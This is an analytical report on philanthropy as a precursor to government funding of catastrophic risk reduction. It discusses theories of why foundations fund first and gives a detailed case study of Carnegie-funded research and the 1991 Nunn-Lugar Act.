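# Philanthropy as a precursor to state funding of catastrophic risk reduction

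## What counts as a government taking over work a foundation began

A private foundation is a charity that spends a private fortune, mostly by making grants. In several fields, foundations paid for work before any government did, and a government later took over the work, the cost or both. Alice Gugelev and Andrew Stern give the example of American kindergartens in a 2015 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Private charities, orphanages and church schools ran the first kindergartens. School boards then added them to public school systems, and by the First World War public kindergartens had almost 19 times as many pupils as private ones.

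Foundations have sometimes paid for work on catastrophic risks before governments took it up. These risks are dangers that are unlikely in any one year but could kill or harm very large numbers of people, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic, an asteroid impact or loss of control over advanced AI. For example, American foundations paid for studies of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons before Congress paid to secure them. Foundations have also paid for work that no government took up.

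A handoff occurs when a government or an intergovernmental body, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), takes over work begun with private charitable money and then funds it, runs it, or both. Telling a handoff from a coincidence requires some knowledge of how charitable and public funding work.

### Foundations and their grants

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Public charities include churches, schools, hospitals and groups that raise money from many sources. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, a private foundation typically has a single main source of money, usually one family or company, and mostly makes grants instead of running its own programmes.

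An organization's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a grant-making foundation. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012), a short institutional history, covers two bodies created by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, created in 1910, is a research institute, while the Corporation, created in 1911, is a grant-making foundation. The B612 Foundation (2015), which describes itself as a nonprofit "dedicated to planetary defense from asteroids", raises money instead of giving it away.

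A private foundation must spend at least 5% of its assets each year on grants, administration and other charitable purposes or pay an excise tax, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation Rules*. A foundation with $1 billion must therefore spend roughly $50 million a year. It has wide freedom to decide how to spend that money and can change its choices from year to year.

That sum is large for a research field but small for a national programme. Grants also tend to end on a fixed date, because funders prefer specific, time-limited projects to the general upkeep of an organisation. Gugelev and Stern cite a count of 144 US nonprofits that grew past $50 million in annual revenue between 1970 and 2003. Foundations were the main funder of two of them, and government was the main funder of about a third.

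Many foundations practise catalytic philanthropy, which is giving meant to get others, usually governments, to act at a scale the giver could not pay for. They usually do this by funding a demonstration project, a small version of a programme run to show that it works before anyone adopts it widely. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Foundation-Government Collaboration in the 1990's* calls this the traditional paradigm and traces it at least to the Ford Foundation's Gray Areas Program, a forerunner of the federal War on Poverty.

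A successful pilot gives a government a reason to fund a programme, but it also shows how much the programme would cost. The same article describes a troubled five-year, $59 million pilot in early childhood education, backed by the Howard Heinz Endowment in Pennsylvania. The endowment intended the state and local governments to take over the cost. Running the programme statewide might have cost $300 million a year, about 25 times the pilot's annual budget. The man in charge of persuading the state reported "not much movement".

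### Public budgets

Federal funding in the United States usually requires two acts of Congress, and the difference between them matters when judging whether the government has taken over a foundation's work. As *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains, an authorization creates or continues an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It may name a sum, but it supplies no money. An appropriation gives the agency authority to commit and spend money from the Treasury, normally on an annual cycle. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require authorization to come first, so Congress can appropriate money for a programme whose authorization has lapsed. It can also authorize a large sum for a programme and then appropriate nothing, so a news report that a bill "authorizes" $100 million does not show that any money has been provided.

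Well over half of federal spending is direct spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. The authorizing law itself provides the money, without a yearly vote, as it does for large entitlement programmes such as Social Security. American programmes for securing foreign nuclear material, finding asteroids or testing AI models, by contrast, need a new appropriation each year.

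Sovereign donors, meaning national governments and the European Commission, also give to international funds. Many of these funds collect pledges in periodic rounds, called replenishments, that are meant to cover the next few years. A pledge is a promise, and Congress still has to appropriate any money the United States pledges.

Public budget lines are usually renewed by default, which gives them a great advantage over grants. Officials, contractors and the people who benefit all have reasons to defend them. But renewal is not guaranteed. In February 2025 Dawn Price, whose California nonprofit pays about $160,000 a month in rent to house 79 people, tried to draw on a federal housing grant online and could not access the money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Government Was Once a Steady Partner for Nonprofits. That's Changing* (2025) opens with Price's story and reports deep cuts, within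 months, across the programmes that taxpayers fund through nonprofits. A government can stop funding work it has taken over, so any statement that it "now pays" for something needs a date.

### Why rare dangers attract little public money

Governments tend not to pay for protection from catastrophe from the start, even if it is worth having. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and government minister, gives several reasons in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture. Nobody can be excluded from the protection. A country that pays to deflect an asteroid also saves its neighbours, for example, so each country has a reason to wait for another to act. Successful prevention is also hard to see, because nothing happens. The costs fall in this year's budget, while the benefits arrive after the next election, many of them for people who are not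 yet born and cannot vote.

There is some evidence on how voters respond to disaster spending, but it is disputed. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, though $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans and found that large majorities favoured prevention, even if it meant higher taxes. They suggest that voters may never hear about the money a government spends on prevention. Under either explanation, a politician gains little by being the first to fund prevention, which leaves room for a private funder.

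### Four things that can pass to the state

A foundation may pay researchers to study a danger and work out a response, and a legislature may later enact something like it. The state then pays for an activity that the foundation never ran and could never have afforded.

When a government takes over a running programme, it receives something concrete, such as a clinic, a research station, a staff or a way of working. The Rockefeller Foundation's International Health Division planned for such transfers from its early years. Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Start of Something Big* lists the principles that took shape under the division's first director, Wickliffe Rose, between 1913 and 1922. Under these principles, public health was fundamentally the government's job. The foundation's aid was temporary, had to strengthen government health agencies, and had to end once governments could manage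 their own operations.

Governments can take over work they fund jointly with foundations by gradually coming to pay the larger share, until the work no longer depends on the foundations. This happened in the early years of international crop research, when the World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, agreed to commit $50 million a year, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gary Toenniessen on Leveraging Research to Transform Global Food Systems*.

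People and tools can move from privately funded work into government, with or without a budget. A researcher on a private salary becomes an official, or an agency adopts a test, dataset or method that a grant paid for. Rose Gottemoeller directed the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow centre from 2006 to 2008, joined the State Department in 2009 and became the chief American negotiator of New START, the arms treaty with Russia. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists the treaty among the Endowment's greatest successes. This kind of transfer is the easiest to claim but also the hardest to prove. Gottemoeller had already held senior posts in the Clinton administration and might well have got the job without her years in Moscow.

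One case can involve several of these at once. People who write a law often join the government to carry it out, and when a programme moves from a foundation to the government, its staff usually move with it.

### Advocacy and permanent joint funding

For a handoff to have taken place, private money must have produced something that the state went on to use, even if that was only a worked-out plan. Advocacy alone does not qualify, though it is often one step in a handoff. In Gugelev and Stern's model of "government adoption", a nonprofit first proves that its programme works and then campaigns for the state to take it on. By contrast, a 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article on the dangers of nuclear weapons, by four former American statesmen including Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, was advocacy alone. It drew attention around the world and helped the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that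 Nunn had founded with the media owner Ted Turner, but it gave no government a programme to run or pay for.

Permanent joint funding is harder to distinguish from a government takeover. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, grew out of a 1999 meeting between staff of the Rockefeller and Gates foundations, the WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank, and the Gates Foundation is still one of its largest donors. If a foundation and a group of governments each expect to keep paying indefinitely, in about the same proportions, nothing has passed from one to the other. A reasonable test is whether the work would survive the foundation's departure largely intact. If it would, the governments have taken over, even if the foundation hasn't left. By that standard, a jointly funded program can become a government takeover without anyone announcing it.

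Gugelev and Stern use the term "sustained service" for private work that never passes to anyone else, and they think it is right only where neither the state nor business can or will meet a lasting need. A foundation that had hoped a government would take over must then either keep paying indefinitely or stop funding the work.

### Three questions for every case

The first question is who paid first, and dates alone may not settle it because public and private money are often mixed from the start. Charles Stiles, one of the two scientists who discovered the American hookworm in the 1890s, was a federal employee who spent years lobbying for a campaign against it. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Public Health*, his agency did not think the need was pressing, and Rockefeller money paid for the campaign. So a philanthropist paid for the first attempt to apply research that the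 government had partly funded.

The next question is who pays for the work now. The answer should be based on appropriations and actual payments, and should include whether the public money funds the original work or only something with a similar name.

The last and by far the hardest question is whether the private work changed what the state did. Answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the grant, since a government may act after a foundation for reasons of its own, such as a war, an epidemic or a senator's long-standing interest. Dividing the public money by the private money that came before it, a ratio funders call leverage, does not help much, because the ratio is evidence of a cause only if the public money would not have come anyway.

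*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) is a good model for judging a grant's effect on government policy. In its own history, Carnegie Corporation says that a study it funded led to the Nunn-Lugar Act, the 1991 law under which the United States helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, found that Senators Nunn and Lugar had both been considering similar legislation before they saw the research. He concluded that the law might have passed without the study, but almost certainly not as fast, and with the Soviet Union falling apart, the speed may have mattered a great deal. Often the useful finding is that a grant brought a public programme forward by some years, or made it larger or better designed, without being the reason it exists.

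### The cases

Carnegie Corporation began a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, eight years before Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act. Rockefeller's hookworm campaign started in the American South in 1909 and grew into the International Health Division, which worked in more than 80 countries before the foundation absorbed it into another division in 1951, three years after the WHO's founding. According to Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021), the Rockefeller and Ford foundations supported two crop-research centres, dating from 1960 and 1963, and public and private donors built an international network, CGIAR, on them in 1971. Hookworm rarely kills directly, and neither it nor low crop yields is a catastrophic risk in the sense above. This report includes these two programmes because they show in unusual detail how a foundation tries to withdraw from its work.

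The B612 Foundation, founded in 2002, later planned a $450 million asteroid-hunting telescope called Sentinel. NASA ended its agreement to support the mission in 2015, according to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, and went on to develop its own telescope, NEO Surveyor. Governments and foundations have both backed the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development, since its launch in 2017. Other foundations paid for pandemic research and exercises in the years before COVID-19 appeared in 2019. The MacArthur Foundation, which had funded nuclear security work since the 1980s, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

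The most recent case is AI. From about 2022, groups with charitable funding developed AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In November 2023 the UK opened the first government institute for testing advanced AI models and studying their risks, and the United States soon followed.

| Case | What might pass to the state |
|---|---|
| Carnegie and Nunn-Lugar | An idea that becomes law; people |
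| Rockefeller health campaigns | A running programme |
| Crop centres and CGIAR | A running programme; the larger share of a shared bill |
| B612 and NEO Surveyor | An idea, which the state carries out with its own design |
| CEPI | The larger share of a shared bill |
| Pandemic grants before COVID-19 | Ideas; people and tools |
| MacArthur and nuclear security | A running programme of grants, once its funder leaves |
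| AI evaluations and AI institutes | People and tools |

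## Why foundations pay first and governments later

A national government can outspend any foundation many times over, so it is not obvious why a foundation would fund a problem first, or why a government would follow when someone else is already paying. Economists and political theorists have offered several explanations, which lead to different expectations about when a handoff should happen.

### Voters who want more than the majority does

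The economist Burton Weisbrod's *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972) starts with collective goods, which benefit many people at once, including people who pay nothing. Weisbrod imagined seven voters who want different amounts of such a good but would all pay the same tax for each unit. Under majority rule, the median voter gets exactly the amount he wants, while three others pay for more than they want and three get less. Those who want more can move away, form a smaller government of their own or buy a private substitute, as a shipowner might buy radar because there are too few lighthouses. They can also pool their money in a charity.

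Suppose that only three of the seven want any of the good. The majority votes for no public spending, and the three set up a charity. If incomes later rise and a fourth voter wants the good too, a majority forms and the government starts to pay. Weisbrod thought demand usually develops unevenly in this way, so he predicted that charities would generally provide a good before governments did. He offered what he called a fragment of evidence from 16th-century England, where philanthropists paid for hospitals, fire-fighting equipment, toll-free roads and harbour cleaning at a time when the government provided few civilian services.

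On this account, growing demand produces the charity first and the public programme later. The order is the same as in a handoff, but the programme might have arrived on the same date without the charity.

The theory has not done especially well in formal tests. Most of these tests examined a different prediction, that places with more varied populations will have larger nonprofit sectors. *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands* (2019) reports that earlier results conflict and that a refined version of the theory also fails. The theory is also an awkward fit for catastrophic risk. Many of the people who would benefit from prevention are not yet born, so a majority of voters might never support it. Yet Gilens, Mendelberg and Short found that most Americans already favour spending on disaster prevention. If they are right, the median voter isn't the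 obstacle, or at least not the only one.

### Where private money runs out

Lester Salamon, a scholar of nonprofits at Johns Hopkins University, thought governments were slower to respond because getting them to act takes so much effort. *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation* (Salamon and Toepler, 2015) explains that somebody has to gather information, rouse a large part of the public, persuade officials, work out a solution, pass a law and set up a programme. A charity needs only a few people with a conviction and some money. Voluntary groups are therefore usually the first to respond to a new problem, even in countries with large welfare states.

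Salamon called the limits of charities "voluntary failure" and named four kinds. Charities can't raise enough money, or raise it reliably enough, for problems on a national scale. Donors favour particular groups and places and neglect others. The people who receive help have no right to it and depend on the giver's goodwill. And organizations that run on volunteers often lack professional skill. Governments are stronger in each area because they can tax, create legal entitlements, set standards and pay for trained staff.

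Salamon expected the state to fund nonprofits rather than replace them, because governments are slower and less flexible. Much of the American system fits this description. By the late 1980s, according to Salamon and Toepler, US nonprofits received about four times as much support from government as from private charity.

Foundations' shortage of money matters most for a handoff to government. A foundation can pay for a dozen researchers indefinitely but not for a fleet of satellites or a stockpile of vaccines. Because this shortage is permanent, the theory explains why a government would eventually have to pay, but not why it starts paying in one decade rather than another, or why it sometimes never starts.

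### Giving as experiment

Nobody can vote a foundation's trustees out of office, and a foundation has no customers to lose. The political theorist Rob Reich, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, thinks this lack of accountability is hard to defend in a democracy but useful in one way, because it lets foundations pay for experiments that will probably fail or that will take decades. Elected officials can rarely do this, because voters expect policies that work and want results before the next election.

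Reich calls this the discovery argument. In his account, a foundation's project "auditions" for adoption by the state, and the foundation succeeds when the state takes over the funding. If the project works, the public can decide through its representatives whether to pay for it, and if it fails, the public has learned something at little expense.

His main example is Andrew Carnegie's library programme, which helped create more than 1,500 American public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Carnegie required each town to commit public money every year, usually 10% of the grant, and when the grants stopped, residents demanded that the towns take over the full cost. This is a clear case of government taking over from philanthropy, but it tested little, because towns already knew what a library was and Carnegie had committed them to paying before the libraries opened.

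In *Catalytic Philanthropy*, Mark Kramer (2009), a consultant to foundations, put less weight on finding things out and more on campaigning. He wrote that effective donors take responsibility for solving a problem instead of choosing among grant applications, mobilize a campaign, use every available tool (including lobbying and advertising), and produce knowledge that leads people to act. Government is only one of the campaign's targets. Kramer admired a small foundation that increased the number of microfinance borrowers in Arab countries from 40,000 to 3 million in seven years, mainly by drawing in investors and other foundations.

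When Kramer discusses governments, his evidence is mostly about timing. In 2004, the Pew Charitable Trusts commissioned a study that estimated a return of $16 for every dollar spent on preschool for poor children. State spending on preschool then rose from $2.9 billion in 2005 to $4.8 billion in 2008. Kramer's claim that the study helped advocates make their case is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much spending would have risen without it.

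Reich would advise a foundation to find out whether something works and then accept the public's decision. Kramer, who thinks a foundation has usually made up its mind and is trying to win, would advise it differently.

### What a pilot is worth

The discovery argument can hold even when most experiments fail. Suppose a programme would cost $100 million and has a 20% chance of producing $400 million in benefits and an 80% chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million, which is less than the cost, so a cautious government declines to fund it.

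Now suppose a $5 million pilot would reveal whether the programme works. The government will pay the $100 million only if the answer is yes. The expected net value is

0.2 × ($400 million − $100 million) − $5 million = $55 million.

The whole gain comes from not having to buy the programme in the four cases out of five where it fails. On these figures, anyone acting for the public should pay up to $60 million for the pilot. A $5 million pilot is worth running even if the chance of success is only about 1 in 60.

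The pilot's value also depends on the government acting on a good result. If the government adopts only half of the programmes that succeed, the pilot's expected value falls to $25 million, and if it adopts fewer than one in twelve, the pilot loses money. A foundation with no way to get its programmes publicly funded may therefore be wasting its money, even if the research is excellent.

A foundation that ran five such pilots would spend $25 million and could expect four to fail and one to be handed off to government, with $100 million of public money behind it. Historians of philanthropy tend to remember the successful pilot, which drew 20 public dollars for each private dollar. The foundation's record is better judged by all five pilots, for which the ratio is four to one.

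Since the whole $55 million goes to the public, the government ought to run the pilot itself. It often does not, because the officials who would have to approve it face an 80% chance of spending $5 million on a failure, which an opponent can call waste. If the pilot succeeds, the benefits may arrive after they have left office.

Purchasing rules add to the difficulty. An American agency normally has to specify what it wants, invite competing bids and deal with protests from losing bidders. That works well for trucks, but it is hard to write a specification when the purpose of the work is to find out what to build. The agency also needs an appropriation that covers the work, so an idea that comes up just after a budget passes may have to wait a year or more, while a foundation can agree to a grant after a few conversations.

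Governments sometimes experiment too. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, a reply to his critics, Reich accepts that American states try out different policies and that the National Science Foundation pays for uncertain research. But he thinks political pressure limits what such bodies can do, and he cites a Senate vote to block nearly all of the agency's funding for political science.

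Foundations may not use the freedom they have. Reich quotes several people who ran or studied large foundations and found them timid. He also points out that a foundation with a reputation to protect has reason to avoid failure. Asked whether foundations take the long risks that would justify their privileges, he answers "I don't know".

### Misleading pilots and dangers that come once

The calculation above assumes that the pilot's results are always correct. Suppose instead that every good programme passes the pilot, but so do a quarter of the bad ones. The expected value drops from $55 million to $35 million, and half of the programmes that the government adopts are useless. If half of the bad ones pass, the expected value drops to $15 million, and two-thirds of the adopted programmes are useless. Even this pilot is worth running on average, though few people looking at the results would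 think so.

Kramer's leading example seems to have been a pilot of this kind. In 2005 the software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel started the Montana Meth Project, which spent about $2 million a year on horrifying advertisements to turn teenagers against methamphetamine. Kramer reported that use among Montana's teenagers fell by 45% in two years. Arizona started a similar campaign and six more states followed, according to the University of Washington's *New research shows massive ad campaign didn't reduce meth use* (2010).

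But use had been falling before the first advertisement ran. When Anderson (2010), in *Does information matter?*, accounted for that trend, the campaign's effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing Montana with places that had no campaign gave the same result, and data on drug treatment admissions were consistent with this. An earlier critical review, *Drugs, money, and graphic ads*, had advised against further public funding for the programme, which was receiving a considerable amount. The usual safeguards are a comparison group and an evaluator who does not work for the funder, but a foundation running its own campaign has little reason to want either.

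For some dangers, a pilot can show whether the equipment works but not how likely the disaster is, and the likelihood matters most. Suppose a disaster would cost $40 billion and has a 1% chance of happening while a protective programme is running. A programme that prevents it is worth $400 million. If the chance is really 0.1%, the same programme is worth $40 million, less than half of what it costs.

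Waiting does not settle which estimate is right either. The chance that nothing happens in a decade is 99% under the higher estimate and 99.9% under the lower one, so a quiet decade gives a government hardly any reason to prefer one to the other.

Foundations can still fund useful work on such dangers, including research into how likely a disaster is, tests of parts of a response, and studies of smaller events of the same kind, such as local outbreaks and small asteroid impacts. But they cannot show a sceptical budget office that the whole programme has worked. Governments take over this sort of work because an argument has persuaded officials or because something has frightened them.

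### Gray Areas, adopted before the results were in

The usual example of a pilot that a government adopted is the Ford Foundation's Gray Areas programme, named after the city slums where it worked. By 1962 Ford had made grants in seven cities, mostly to new nonprofit corporations that were meant to get schools, welfare agencies and job services to work together. In New Haven, which became the model, ten new schools were also to serve as community centres, each with a director who would coordinate health, welfare and legal help for the neighbourhood.

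In October 1963 President Kennedy told his chief economic adviser, Walter Heller, to assemble proposals for an attack on poverty the following year, according to the official history of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the federal War on Poverty. Heller's staff had collected 58 ideas from government departments when Kennedy was assassinated. President Johnson told them to go ahead at full speed, but they still needed something to distinguish the plan from existing programmes.

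David Hackett led the staff of a federal committee on juvenile delinquency, and his associate Richard Boone knew the Gray Areas projects in detail. They suggested community action, in which local agencies would coordinate every kind of help for the poor. William Cannon of the Budget Bureau proposed trying it in ten demonstration areas. Within a week in mid-December, community action went from a minor part of the plan to the whole of it. Congress wrote it into the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 and required the "maximum feasible participation" of the people it was meant to serve.

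Ford's ideas and the experience from its projects clearly reached the statute. But the government didn't wait for the projects' results, and waiting is what makes a pilot valuable in the calculation above. Sanford Kravitz, a member of the delinquency committee's staff, later described the contribution of Ford's projects and the committee's own as mixed in each city. He thought they had mattered because they forced long-neglected problems into public view. That role is closer to Kramer's campaign than to Reich's experiment.

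Ford was not the only funder. The federal committee paid for planning in sixteen cities, and the National Institute of Mental Health had paid for the planning of Mobilization for Youth, a large project in New York. The official history calls the committee, not Ford, the "seminal force" behind community action. A federal agency had some reason to credit a federal body, but the grants show that private and public pilots ran at the same time.

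Early adoption also cut some experiments short. In the winter of 1963–64 the North Carolina Fund, a small foundation that Ford had helped to finance, invited proposals from all 100 counties in the state, received 51 and chose eleven communities. Its director, George Esser, recalls in *The Role of a State-Wide Foundation in the War on Poverty* that the new law interrupted the planning. His board felt it could not in good conscience spend private money on experiments that public money would now cover, and it told the staff to help communities apply for federal grants instead.

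The national programme soon ran into trouble. The Metropole's *From Community Action to Community Policing* (2019) describes residents using the Gray Areas organizations to press their complaints against city hall, and the local agencies set up under the 1964 law fought with mayors and police departments in the same way. Many people at Ford became embarrassed by their part in the programme. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that is hostile to the whole enterprise, says the Johnson administration seized on Ford's model because it was the handiest available. The official history supports it on that narrow point. Johnson wanted a programme quickly, and Ford had already paid people to develop one.

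### Crowding out

The North Carolina board stopped paying because the government had started. Economists call this crowding out, and in the simplest theory of giving it is complete. Peter Warr (1983) and then Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian (1986) worked out the theory. A donor has income *w*, gives *g* and keeps *x*, so that *x* + *g* = *w*. She cares only about what she keeps and about the total, *G*, that everyone gives to the cause. If other people give *H*, then *G* = *g* + *H*, and adding *H* to both sides of her budget produces

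*x* + *G* = *w* + *H*.

In effect she chooses the total, and other people's gifts count as part of her income. If the government taxes her $10 and spends it on the same cause, her income *w* falls by $10 and the amount from others, *H*, rises by $10. Because *w* + *H* is unchanged, she wants the same total as before, so she gives $10 less, which fully offsets the government's spending.

Warr showed that moving income between donors leaves the total unchanged for the same reason. But Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that the total goes up if the government taxes people who were giving nothing, or taxes a donor more than she was giving.

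The result also depends on the donor not caring who gives. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* explains that the basic hypothesis quickly fails under more realistic assumptions. Many people, for instance, like to give for its own sake and would not regard a tax as a substitute. A public grant can also attract donors, who may take it as a sign that a charity is well run.

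Studies disagree on whether government spending reduces private donations, an effect known as crowding out. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled earlier estimates in *Government support and charitable donations* and found that about two-thirds showed crowding out, while the rest showed the opposite. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method. In experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in studies of actual giving it was associated with an increase of about 6 cents. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compared four theories of how government funding and donations interact and concluded that none of them explains why the results vary.

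These studies examine how donors react to governments. How governments react to donors matters more for a handoff, and there the same algebra gives a discouraging result. A department with $1 billion that always devoted 5% of the money available to it to a certain danger would spend $50 million on its own. If a foundation gave $20 million for the same work, the department would behave as if it had $1.02 billion, want total spending of $51 million, and cut its own spending to $31 million. The foundation's $20 million would add only $1 million to the total. If the foundation had promised $60 million, the department would have spent nothing.

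Real budgets adjust less readily than this, and a department that spends nothing on a danger has nothing to cut. But it can delay starting, and some people have said that B612's promise of a private telescope delayed NASA's. In Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, the political theorist Eric Beerbohm asks more generally how Reich's foundations can avoid displacing public goods that citizens ought to provide for themselves.

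Whether private money discourages or encourages public money probably depends on what it buys. If a foundation pays for the finished service, the government has less left to do. If it pays for a pilot or a detailed plan, the government's next dollar is more likely to go to something that works. A foundation that runs a successful pilot for twenty years may have both effects, because it shows the government that the programme works and that it can continue without public money.

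### Predictions for the cases

The theories mostly agree that private money will come first, but they differ over what happens just before a government takes over and who runs the work afterwards. Gray Areas counts against the discovery argument, since the government acted before it had the results. It fits voluntary failure theory better, because federal money went largely to local agencies, many of them nonprofits.

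| Explanation | When a government should take over | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Government failure (minority demand) | Once most voters want the work, whether or not a foundation's project succeeded | A takeover that most voters neither wanted nor noticed |
| Voluntary failure | When the cost outgrows private money; the state pays and nonprofits keep running the work | The state builds its own version, or stays out after private money has run short |
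| Discovery | After a trial has produced good results | A takeover before the results, or after bad ones |
| Catalytic campaign | After a funder has organized support among officials and the public, even if the evidence is weak | A takeover in which the funder's allies played no part |
| Crowding out | When private money is clearly too small or about to end; later, or never, if a foundation offers to pay for everything | A government that starts sooner or spends more after a foundation has offered to pay the whole bill |

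## Research grants that became law: Carnegie and the Nunn-Lugar programme

The Nunn-Lugar Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in December 1991, let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons. The programme has officially been called Cooperative Threat Reduction since 1993. Foundations had paid for much of the research behind it. They funded studies and meetings rather than a pilot like Ford's in the Gray Areas cities, because no private body could have taken apart a Soviet missile.

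### Eight years of grants

Carnegie Corporation of New York started its Avoiding Nuclear War programme in 1983, a year after the psychiatrist David Hamburg became the foundation's president. According to Carnegie, the grants paid for research on arms control, contacts between American and Soviet experts, and American institutions that studied international security, a subject the foundation wanted to revive.

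The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989. The last was worth $5 million over five years. The W. Alton Jones Foundation's part was smaller, or at least less well recorded. With Carnegie and MacArthur, it supported a group of American and Soviet scientists who worked out arms-control options for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The three also backed experiments by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, in verifying arms agreements. Jones and Carnegie paid for a series of Washington dinners where their grantees met officials from Congress and the administration. These details come from histories that Soskis collected, several of them written by people who had made or received the grants.

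John Steinbruner and his colleagues at Brookings used this money to develop an idea they called cooperative security, in which the two superpowers would be open with each other about how they guarded their weapons and would work together to reduce them. Brookings formed a consortium with research centres at Harvard, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment. Ashton Carter, a physicist by training, led the Harvard team, and William Perry led the Stanford team. The Carnegie Corporation also funded a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force through grants to Brookings, and in 1991 the task force produced the study that reached Congress.

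### The autumn of 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow detained Gorbachev for several days and disabled the device he carried for authorizing a nuclear launch, according to Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey's *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2017). Soon afterwards Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest. Carnegie and MacArthur had supported Aspen's seminars for members of Congress, though it is not clear whether they paid for the Budapest conference. Another participant invited Nunn to Moscow, where he met Gorbachev. He came home convinced that "they and we had a huge, huge security problem".

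Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House of Representatives, had already proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union. Nunn persuaded him to add help with dismantling nuclear weapons, and they tried to put the combined plan into the annual defence bill. But foreign aid was unpopular that autumn and the White House gave them little support. On 13 November Nunn withdrew the Nunn-Aspin amendment.

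The Harvard team finished its study the same month. In *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991) considered what might happen to some 27,000 nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke apart. Control might pass to several new republics, someone might seize or use a weapon without authority, and weapons or materials might leave the country. The team recommended that the United States help to move, store, disable and dismantle the weapons.

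On 19 November, six days after the withdrawal, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn, Senator Richard Lugar and their aides. Carter presented the study. By Carter and Perry's own account, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan. Carter stayed behind with three of the aides to draft the legislation. Two days later, sixteen senators from both parties heard the same briefing over breakfast and agreed to back the proposal.

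The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 on Monday, 25 November. The U.S. Senate's list of roll-call votes gives this date, as does the transcript in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991). A Los Angeles Times report from that week, *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*, also puts the vote on a Monday. Some later accounts give other dates. Carter and Perry give 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day, and Budjeryn and colleagues give the 27th.

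The $700 million in that headline combined $500 million for dealing with weapons and $200 million for an airlift of food and medicine. The senators approved the airlift money a few hours after the weapons money. The final law allowed $400 million for weapons and $100 million for the airlift.

Congress authorized the $400 million but did not appropriate it, so the Pentagon had to take it from its existing operations and maintenance accounts, and had to do so again the next year. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, had seen this problem coming during the debate. He did not want people to say that the Senate had adopted the amendment and then done nothing for two months for lack of an appropriation.

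### Two amendments, twelve days apart

Nunn's plan failed on 13 November and passed on 25 November. When the first version failed, Nunn was already determined to act, Soviet officials had already asked for help and the Soviet Union was already falling apart, so these conditions alone cannot explain why the plan later passed. The foundations' admirers attribute the change to Carter's briefings.

Unfortunately for this argument, the plan itself had changed too.

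| | Nunn-Aspin | Nunn-Lugar |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican, with 24 other senators |
| Size | Grew out of a $1 billion aid plan | Up to $500 million, with the airlift as a separate amendment |
| Purposes | Humanitarian aid, weapons destruction, conversion of defence industry, environmental clean-up, training and housing for officers | Destroying, moving, storing and safeguarding weapons, and preventing their spread |
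| Case made for it | Partly aid to a country in trouble | American self-defence |

The news had also got worse. On 15 November two Soviet analysts, Sergei Rogov and Andrei Kokoshin, warned Nunn and Lugar that the republics might fight over the weapons. Around 20 November the Soviet Defence Ministry threatened to use force against groups that attacked its bases. Ukraine was about to vote on independence. Nobody can separate the effect of Carter's briefing from those of a Republican co-sponsor, a smaller bill and a week of alarming reports.

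There is also no count of how many senators changed their minds. Soskis writes that several who had voted against Nunn-Aspin changed their votes, but the Senate's list shows no recorded vote on Nunn-Aspin. Senators' floor statements suggest that different things persuaded different people. Nunn cited the Harvard study, and Lugar listed the same dangers. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, said that visiting Soviet scientists had made a "very, very compelling case". David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, spoke of warnings from the intelligence agencies.

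Of the explanations for handoffs in the previous section, the catalytic campaign fits best, because people close to the funder organized support among legislators very quickly. Congress was hardly following the median voter, since opposition to foreign aid was rising when it acted, and it had no trial results to act on. Voluntary failure theory is partly right, since the state had to pay for work that no charity could afford, but the Pentagon and its contractors did most of that work, and nonprofits had little role.

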